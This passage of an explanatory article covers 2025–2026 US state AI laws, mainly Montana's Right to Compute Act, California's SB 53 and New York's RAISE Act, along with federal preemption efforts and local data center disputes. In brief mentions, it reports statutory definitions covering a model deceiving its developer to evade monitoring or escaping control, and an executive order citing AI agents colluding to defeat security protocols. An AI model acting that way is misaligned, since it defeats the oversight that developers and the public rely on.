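# Montana's Right to Compute Act and other light-touch state AI laws of 2025

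## Two approaches to AI law in the states

In 2025 American states began to adopt two opposed kinds of law about artificial intelligence. California and New York passed frontier safety laws, which place safety and reporting duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Montana and Utah passed "light-touch" laws, which limit or relax AI regulation, or add only narrow duties. In April Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", a claimed right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Under the law, government may limit this right only for strong reasons. That spring Utah extended an AI statute with narrow disclosure duties and a programme that relaxes rules for companies testing AI products.

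States write most American AI law because Congress has passed no general AI statute, only narrow measures such as a 2025 law on intimate images published without consent. The US Constitution lets states legislate for health, safety and commerce unless a valid federal law displaces theirs, and states already regulated many of the fields that AI touches, such as insurance, schools and professional licensing. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the federal debate stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government, and California passed its own AI safety law.

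*Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports 986 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, spread across all 50 states. Much of this legislation was narrow. For example, 35 states already had laws on sexual deepfakes. Supporters of broader consumer protection and safety laws had begun the year with high hopes, but by April their push was slowing. MultiState attributed the slowdown to fear of foreign competition, heightened by excitement over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to the new Trump administration's shift in policy. Governors were also doubtful. Virginia's Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems in March 2025, and California's Gavin Newsom had vetoed a frontier safety bill the previous autumn.

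### Frontier safety laws

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models, among other things, to maintain the ability to shut a model down completely. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a group of AI researchers, who reported in June 2025, and the legislature based a milder bill on their recommendations. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin described it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

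The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to AI developers based on computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The bill places the heavier duties only on large frontier developers. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that their models might need legislation later.

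Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models against theft, and uses outside evaluators. It must summarize its risk assessments at each release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Act also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report serious dangers.

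The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The statute also limits the incidents that developers must report to four kinds, three of which require that harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

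SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk and does not require an official to approve a model before release. A large developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only when a large developer fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework. In principle, then, a company with a vague framework is less likely to be penalized than one with a demanding framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

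New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. This made New York the second state with such a law, according to Clark's *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). Hochul signed on the understanding that the legislature would amend the Act. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the Act much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million,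 and any later one $3 million instead of $30 million. They also replaced a test based on computing with a revenue test identical to California's.

The definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amending bill, are almost word for word those of SB 53. The framework and the release reports carry over as well. The differences lie mostly in supervision:

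| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to believe, that one occurred |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years that names major owners, plus a share of the office's costs |
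| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No |

The New York office can also write rules that add reporting and publication duties. This power may matter more than the penalties, since it lets the duties grow without a new statute. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), therefore treated parts of the Act as a marked departure from California's, despite the alignment between the two laws.

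As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act takes effect within weeks. New York opened its registration portal in November, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a third such law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, judged mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

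California has moved beyond transparency. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them as a California-only regime that would take effect while national and international standards were still being developed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that later that month he ordered agencies to draft further safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. As background, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products. In November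 the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Light-touch laws, strict scrutiny and the sandbox

Under the other approach, people may compute as they like unless the government can justify a limit. American courts normally apply "rational-basis review" to ordinary business rules, upholding a rule if the legislature could have had some sensible reason for it. In practice, rules nearly always pass. A law that limits a fundamental right usually faces a much harder test, strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning a public purpose important enough to justify limiting the right, and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more than that purpose needs.

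A dispute about road signs shows how the test works. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let political signs be as large as 32 square feet and stay up for months. It limited signs directing people to an event, such as a church service, to six square feet and a few hours around the event. A small church sued. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the code treated signs differently according to their message. The town said the code protected the look of its streets and traffic safety. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that both interests were compelling, but struck the code down because a small sign pointing to a church is no uglier or more distracting than a large one promoting a candidate. The town would probably have won under rational-basis review.

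Montana's Act applies a test like strict scrutiny, with its own definition of a compelling interest, to government limits on computing, which courts would otherwise treat mostly as ordinary commerce. The government therefore has to justify its restrictions in court, whereas California's SB 53 requires large developers to account to the state for their conduct. The two approaches could coexist. A law like SB 53 might well survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass casualties is among the most compelling public purposes. The dispute would be over whether the law was tailored narrowly enough to that purpose.

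A regulatory sandbox, the gentler version of the light-touch approach, lets a company test a product under relaxed rules. The company identifies an existing rule that stands in its way, and the regulator agrees to waive or soften it for a fixed time, often for a limited number of customers. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reports what happens. When the test ends, the company must comply with the ordinary rules unless the state has decided to change them. Britain's financial regulator opened an early and widely copied sandbox for financial products in 2016. Utah applies the idea to AI through individual contracts, which it calls regulatory mitigation agreements. Sandboxes can give a legislature evidence about a rule before it rewrites the rule. Customers in the test have less legal protection than everyone else, so their safety depends largely on the safeguards in each contract.

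### Federal attempts to restrain the states

Federal law can preempt, or override, any state AI law, strict or light. States can likewise preempt the rules of their own cities and counties. SB 53, for example, overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they were adopted on or after January 1, 2025. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication, where a state law conflicts with a federal one. A president has much less power to do so, because an executive order does not override state law unless a statute or the Constitution gives it that force.

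The first big attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws was in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a national standard. In July the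 Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has objected to each step on the ground that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traced the exchange and still listed a court ruling on these theories as an open question at the end of November 2026. But pressure can weaken state laws without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court decided the suits, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices. The suits may not have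 been the only cause, since Colorado legislators had proposed narrowing the Act as early as spring 2025.

The question is now back in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's auditing laws cover those subjects, so the bill's effect on them depends heavily on what counts as "new". In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January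 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which makes a floor more likely. A floor would let California keep any stricter rules. Montana's right to compute would not exempt anyone from the federal duties, because a state statute cannot limit what Congress requires.

The December 2025 order exempted state laws on data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, from the preemption statute that the administration planned to propose, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that the order's separate provisions on withholding funds contain no such exemption, so a state that restricts data centers might keep its law and still lose federal money. For now, states are taking opposite approaches. West Virginia has forbidden counties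 and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way", while Hochul has imposed a temporary moratorium on building new ones in New York.

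## What Montana's Act says and how it has been used

Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Right to Compute Act as Senate Bill 212 in January 2025. He had earlier backed the state's data privacy law and several laws favorable to cryptocurrency, according to MultiState. The Senate passed the bill 50 to 0, and the House passed it 61 to 38. In the House, every Republican who voted supported the bill, and all but three of the Democrats who voted opposed it.

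Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16, and the Act took effect on his signature. Some sources date the signing to April 17, which is when the bill received its chapter number in the state's laws. Both events are in the bill history that Olness and Dietrich (2025), in *Senate Bill 212*, compiled for the newsroom Montana Free Press.

### The right and its limits

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) opens with findings that the state constitution's rights to property and freedom of expression "embody the notion" of a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computers. The clauses on those rights don't mention computing, so this is the legislature's own interpretation, which Montana's courts are free to reject.

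Under the Act's operative section, any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny. If a state agency required owners of powerful AI chips to register them, it would ordinarily probably need only a sensible reason. Under the Act, it would have to show that registration serves a public purpose of the highest importance and that no lighter rule would work.

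The Act defines "computational resources" very broadly, as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps people to process, store, send or use information. Read literally, the definition includes phones, pocket calculators and filing cabinets. It very probably includes data centers too, because it covers infrastructure and because the Act elsewhere mentions data centers as a possible subject of restrictions.

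The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
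- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that data centers create

A court could also accept other purposes, such as preventing deaths from an AI-assisted attack. Even a rule that serves a listed purpose must be necessary and narrowly tailored.

Nuisance is the example that matters most to cities and counties. A common-law nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with neighbors' use of their land or with rights the public shares. Constant noise from cooling equipment could qualify. Higher regional electricity bills probably would not, so a county worried about power prices would have to persuade a court that limiting them is a compelling interest that the Act does not list.

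The wording also leaves some doubt about when the test applies. In the operative section, the phrase "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression" follows the reference to restrictions on computing. The phrase may mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or it may limit the test to restrictions that do. Under the narrower reading, a challenger would first have to prove an infringement, and a city could reply that courts have long accepted ordinary zoning as a legitimate limit on property. The findings favor the broader reading, since they apply the same test to "any restrictions" on computing without the extra phrase.

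### How the shutdown duty disappeared

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) combined the new right with a safety duty. Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a risk management policy and review it every year.

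Zolnikov himself requested the committee amendment to *Senate Bill No. 212* that removed these duties. The amendment required only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the deployer develops after putting the system into use. Before final passage, the legislature also widened the permitted reasons for restricting computing and dropped fees from the list of government actions the Act covers.

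| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Return to human control | Required within a reasonable time | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Must include a fallback and a plan for operating without the AI | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognized framework |
| Review and testing | Annual review, plus testing | None |
| AI systems covered | Any that control critical infrastructure | Only "critical" AI, with many exclusions |
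| Compelling interests | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
| Government fees | Listed as a government action | Not listed |

Some accounts still report a shutdown duty. The tracker by Olness and Dietrich, for example, describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which is true only of the earlier version. The section now in force, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), contains no such duty. It requires the deployer to consider a recognized framework for its policy, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section sets no deadline for the policy, and the deployer does not have to update it or show it to anyone.

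The amendment also made it slightly harder for a state agency to require an off switch by regulation. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure as a compelling interest, but the Act lists only the risk management policy. An agency could still argue that human control of a power plant is a compelling interest, and would probably succeed, though it could not rely on the list to show this.

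Even the policy duty is narrow. It applies only when the AI system makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the term for decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the duty might not cover software that balances a power grid, even though the section appears to be aimed at such software.

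The Act excludes systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, along with cybersecurity, database and similar tools. It also excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Many commercial chatbots meet that condition. An operator might claim the same exclusion for an AI agent built on a chatbot's model, though a court could well decide that an agent running plant equipment does more than inform its users. These exclusions affect only the policy duty. A chatbot is still a computational resource, so the Act protects people's right to use one.

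### Whom the Act binds

The Act covers restrictions by the state, its counties, cities and towns, and every branch and agency of their governments. On its face, this includes the legislature. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so it cannot stop a later legislature from changing the law. If the 2027 legislature required a license to train large AI models, and that requirement conflicted with the Act, a court would normally apply the newer and more specific law. Lawmakers could also exempt the license from the Act, declare in their findings that it meets the Act's test, or repeal the Act.

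The state constitution binds the legislature, so a company could argue that the license violates the constitutional rights named in the findings. But lawmakers cannot change what the constitution protects by passing a statute. If the Montana Supreme Court decided that the property and expression clauses protect computing, that protection would not depend on the Act. A constitutional amendment could have prevented the legislature from overriding the right, but it would have needed the voters' approval.

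Agencies, cities and counties cannot repeal a state law, so the Act works mainly as a form of preemption. It restrains other parts of government but leaves state lawmakers free to act. Its preamble fits this reading, calling the legislature "the proper branch of government" to set policy on computing. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) shows the Act in a chapter on "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property", but the Act's definitions extend it to local government.

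Supporters see value in the Act even if a later legislature can override it. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a "clear statutory presumption in favor of lawful compute" reduces uncertainty for investors. Such a presumption could guide courts when a later statute is ambiguous. It could also guide lawmakers, since opponents of a new restriction could ask them to show that it meets the standard. This influence would be more political than legal. The presumption should be more useful to investors in data centers, whose projects often depend on local zoning, than to AI developers worried about a new state law.

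The Act names no enforcement agency and gives nobody an express right to sue, though a company that objects to a local rule can use general procedures, such as asking a court to declare an ordinance invalid. The Act also sets no penalty, so a deployer that never writes a risk management policy faces none under it. California, by contrast, can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework.

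### Yellowstone County

In August 2025 the developer Quantica Infrastructure proposed a data center campus on 5,000 acres near Broadview, a town of about 140 people north of Billings. The plans included 12 to 16 large buildings, and the company estimated its near-term power needs at 1,100 megawatts, according to Lloyd in *Signature-gathering deadline for data center petition changed to past tense*. Residents who were worried about water and electricity rates urged the county to block the project.

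County officials doubted that they could legally regulate data centers. Vanderby (2026) reported in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* that the Act had "effectively tied county commissioners' hands". "We don't know what we have the power to do," said commission chair Mark Morse. The Act may have discouraged the county from regulating without any court applying it.

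Other laws, however, defeated the residents' main campaign. Kassi Solberg, who lives near the site, led a petition for a ballot initiative requiring two-thirds of voters to approve any new data center. In July 2026 the commissioners voted to ask a court whether the initiative was legal. Their lawyers relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent case in which the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded counties' zoning authority (Drew 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). The county's suit likewise argued that the data center initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority", according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*. The county could have made this objection without the Right to Compute Act.

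A missed deadline then stopped the initiative. The county had told Solberg she had until August 12 to collect 16,650 signatures. On July 30 Quantica alerted the county attorney to a different statute that set the deadline at July 13. Judge Ed Zink agreed in August that the deadline had passed. He called the county's error "regrettable", but noted that Solberg had collected only 7,706 signatures by August 3, according to KXLF's *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data-center measure*.

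The earlier deadline came from a separate 2025 election law. It also disrupted a similar initiative in Butte-Silver Bow, where a judge temporarily barred officials from rejecting signatures because of the deadline (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*).

The Act might have become the main obstacle if Yellowstone's voters had passed the initiative. A rule that every data center must win two-thirds of the vote, whatever its size, noise or water use, would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. The Act is much less relevant to a second initiative, which would make the county immediately disclose its communications with the data center industry, because that rule would not restrict anyone's computing. The commissioners nevertheless voted 3 to 0 in October to seek judicial review of the second initiative (Tollefson 2026, *Yellowstone County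 sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*).

### Missoula

Missoula County was less cautious, and on July 9, 2026 its commissioners approved a one-year moratorium on new or expanded data centers outside the city of Missoula. The Idaho company Krambu had proposed a data center of up to 29 megawatts at a former mill in Bonner, although the property's owner withdrew support that same week. The county can extend the moratorium for a second year but cannot ban data centers permanently, according to Fairbanks's *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. By late October it had finished studying the issue and was considering new zoning rules, according to Volheim's *Missoula County has finished its data center study* (2026).

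To impose the moratorium, the commissioners had to identify an emergency, and they cited noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. If someone challenged the moratorium under the Act, the moratorium's time limit and accompanying study would help the county argue that it was narrowly tailored. Noise and vibration also fit the Act's nuisance example. But the county's planning director described energy and water consumption as the crux of the emergency, and energy use fits that example less well.

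The lawsuit concerns the city of Missoula's own zoning rules. In July, city officials told the council that the new code allowed data centers only in heavy industrial areas, of which the city had none. A developer would have to persuade the planning commission and the council to rezone land. The code made an exception for buildings where data center operations took up less than 50% of the floor space. CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because its computing equipment occupied about 20% of its facility, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026).

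City staff called the exception a "loophole", according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026). The council closed it with an ordinance that defines a data center by its equipment instead of its floor space. The new definition covers CubCloud and prevents it from expanding.

The council adopted this ordinance in October 2026, although MATR, a Montana business news site, dates it to 2025. Volheim (2026), in *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*, reported that the city was still considering the change on September 28, 2026. Weiss reported in November that the council had acted the month before, as did Volheim (2026) in *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*.

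CubCloud sued the city on November 4, 2026, with lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that campaigns for right-to-compute laws. The company argues that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Goldwater's Dave Roland said the city was targeting data centers as "the wrong type of business". He argued that a rule aimed at noise, light or pollution would not have covered a company like CubCloud.

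CubCloud is well placed to bring this case because the Act protects owners' use of their computational resources, and CubCloud already owns and runs its equipment. A developer that has only proposed a data center would have a weaker claim, because a city could argue that it isn't restricting the use of any computers, since the developer has none there.

The city has not yet set out its defense in court. It could argue that it regulates where data centers operate without forbidding anyone to own or use computers, and that a company can still request rezoning. It could also rely on the nuisance example, which covers preventing nuisances as well as ending them. That argument has a tailoring problem, because limits on noise, water use or generator emissions would address nuisances directly without restricting a small facility that causes none. Unless the city can show why such limits would fail,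 CubCloud has the stronger argument on this point. The city might avoid the problem if the court decides that the Act's test applies only to restrictions that infringe constitutional rights.

City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance if served with the suit. As of November 10, the city had not responded in court. Council member Kristen Jordan was preparing a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. The moratorium could weaken the city's defense, because rezoning land would no longer allow a company to build a data center during those two years.

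The legislature meets in early 2027 and may change the law before the courts settle what it means. It could exempt zoning from the Act or, like West Virginia, forbid local limits on data centers outright. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, expects resistance to local rules. Before the vote on the county's moratorium, he said the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

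## The campaign for right-to-compute laws in other states

The Goldwater Institute, whose lawyers represent CubCloud against Missoula, is one of several free-market groups that want other states to copy Montana's Act. Lawmakers in at least six other states have proposed a right to compute. As of early December 2026, none of those states appears to have enacted one.

### From cryptocurrency mining to a model bill

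In 2023 Zolnikov, who later sponsored Montana's Right to Compute Act, introduced a forerunner to it, a bill to protect a "right to mine" cryptocurrency. Miners earn digital coins by running computers around the clock. The machines use a lot of electricity and their cooling fans are noisy, so some local governments restricted mining, which the bill aimed to stop them from doing. The full title of the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Cryptocurrency Laws* includes the words "prohibiting local government powers related to digital asset mining".

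The law now in force, the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), bars cities and counties from keeping mining businesses out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on miners that data centers do not face. Outside industrial zones, a county could still be strict with miners if it was equally strict with data centers. The Right to Compute Act goes further by requiring the county to justify its rules for data centers too.

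Some of the same interests are active elsewhere. Steve Demetriou, a sponsor of Ohio's right-to-compute bill, has also promoted a cryptocurrency bill that would limit zoning restrictions on mining. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), a volunteer campaign called RightToCompute.ai receives technical support from Haltia.AI, a Dubai startup, and from a consortium of AI and blockchain companies. The release does not mention financial support. The campaign presents the right as a defense against large technology companies as well as governments, although the laws it supports restrain only governments.

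In Montana the main promoter was the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, credit the Act's passage to Frontier's Tanner Avery and his colleagues. They were writing for the State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks across the country. Frontier's founder, Kendall Cotton, has since made the case to other states, including in a podcast by Frazier and Cotton (2026), *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?*

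The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) then took the idea nationwide. ALEC is a conservative organization that writes model bills and has more than 2,000 state legislators as members. It accepts tax-deductible gifts from businesses, foundations and individuals. Gianforte signed Montana's Act in April 2025, before ALEC's task forces, which include private-sector members, approved a model right-to-compute bill that July, according to MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025). ALEC's guide for legislators, *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), says Montana's law "helped inspire" the model.

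ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* matches Montana's law almost word for word in its preamble, legal test and four examples of a compelling interest. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes the two texts as "essentially identical". But the model omits the only duty that Montana places on users of AI, which is to write a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. It lists such a policy only among the purposes that could justify a restriction. A state that adopted the model unchanged would limit its government's power over computing without adding a safety duty.

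The model bill is also part of a wider effort against local land-use rules. At the same meeting, ALEC approved a Private Property Restoration Act, which would have courts apply their highest standard of review to local zoning. Both bills rely on that standard, and a data center developer could benefit from either.

Several other groups have joined the campaign, including the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. Its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) misstates the bills' legal test, saying that the government must prove a "legitimate interest" in regulating computation. That is the term used in rational-basis review. The bills require a compelling interest, which is far harder to show.

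### Two attempts in New Hampshire

New Hampshire first considered putting the right in its constitution. In January 2025 Representative Keith Ammon, a Republican, proposed an amendment, CACR 6, that would have protected people's right to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" and forbidden laws that unreasonably burdened that right with "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations". Unlike Montana's Act, the amendment would have bound the legislature as well as agencies and towns.

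The House Judiciary Committee rejected the amendment 17 to 0. According to its report in the record of the New Hampshire General Court, the committee objected that the amendment lacked clear definitions and could lead to extensive litigation, including harassing lawsuits over the cost of internet service. Members also asked whether it might weaken efforts to protect children from harmful material online or give constitutional protection to predators, and they feared that a constitutional right would be very hard to adjust later. The full House rejected the amendment by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Relating to the right to compute*.

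On the same day, the House formally introduced Ammon's second attempt, HB 1124, an ordinary bill that closely followed ALEC's model and so supplied the definitions that CACR 6 lacked. Its text, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), omits the duty in Montana's law to write a risk management policy, as ALEC's model does, and adds privacy to the constitutional rights that support the right to compute. It also avoids the doubt about when Montana's test applies. The bill covers any restriction on lawful computing "or" any other infringement of those rights, so a challenger would not first have to prove that a rule infringed a constitutional right.

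Supporters overstated what the bill would do. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito told a House committee that the government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". The bill requires no such advance review, so a new rule would take effect as usual and stand until someone challenged it in court. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) promised innovators an "avenue for redress", but neither the bill nor Montana's Act expressly gives anyone a right to sue.

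The House committee endorsed HB 1124 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11. That week the House voted down a one-year moratorium on new data centers. It also rejected, by 185 to 156, a bill to create a separate electricity rate for very large users, according to Business NH Magazine.

Although the House approved the bill easily, 96 of the 108 public submissions opposed it and 11 supported it, according to NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). People who submit testimony are not a representative sample, but the count suggests that there was real opposition. In May the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 5 to 0 to send the bill to "interim study", and the Senate agreed on May 14. The New Hampshire General Court's docket gives no reasons. Because the legislature's two-year term was ending, this effectively killed the bill, and supporters will need to introduce a new one.

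### Ohio and the remaining states

Of the bills still pending, Ohio's HB 392 has come closest to passing. Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced it on July 7, 2025, shortly before ALEC approved its model. It would forbid any "political subdivision or state agency" to restrict lawful computing unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This wording excludes the legislature, which Montana's Act also leaves unrestricted in practice, though not explicitly. Like Montana's Act, the bill would also require a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

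The Abundance Institute, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio free-market think tank, testified in favor of H.B. 392 at a hearing in October 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature. In his testimony for the Abundance Institute, *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Barkley asked for a stricter definition of a compelling interest. He warned that regulators could use the original wording to justify broad restrictions "in the name of safety or convenience". He also suggested adding a section on how people and companies could dispute violations, which Montana's Act lacks. The Mackinac Center in Michigan hosts his testimony on its website.

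The committee tightened the definition by adopting Montana's phrase. Its version, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, requires an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public". The committee approved the amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. As of August, the full House had not passed it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the legislature's term ends this month.

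South Carolina's H. 4657 also includes the infrastructure duty. Three House members sponsored it, with support from the Palmetto Promise Institute, but it had not advanced beyond introduction by spring 2026. Lawmakers also proposed versions in Virginia, South Dakota and Idaho. None of these had become law by April 21, when ALEC's advocacy affiliate, ALEC Action, wrote to New Hampshire's senators. Its letter, *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), said their state would be "second in the nation after Montana".

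Hostility to data centers has probably made these bills harder to pass. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 32% of the data center bills he reviewed in summer 2025 would have created or increased incentives for the industry. The share fell to 11% in the 2026 legislatures. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but sorting them somewhat differently would be unlikely to reverse such a large change.

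### Punishing harm or licensing computing power

The promoters' best argument is that the law should punish harmful conduct and leave the tools alone. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Requiring permission to compute burdens everyone who would have done no harm, and officials cannot foresee which uses they are preventing. Barkley and Chinault give the example of a Japanese bakery whose attempt to solve a checkout problem eventually helped cancer patients.

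They offer several examples of what would infringe the right:

- A family needs the state's permission to run a powerful server or AI system at home.
- A startup cannot release software until it passes a vague licensing process, simply because the product uses advanced AI.
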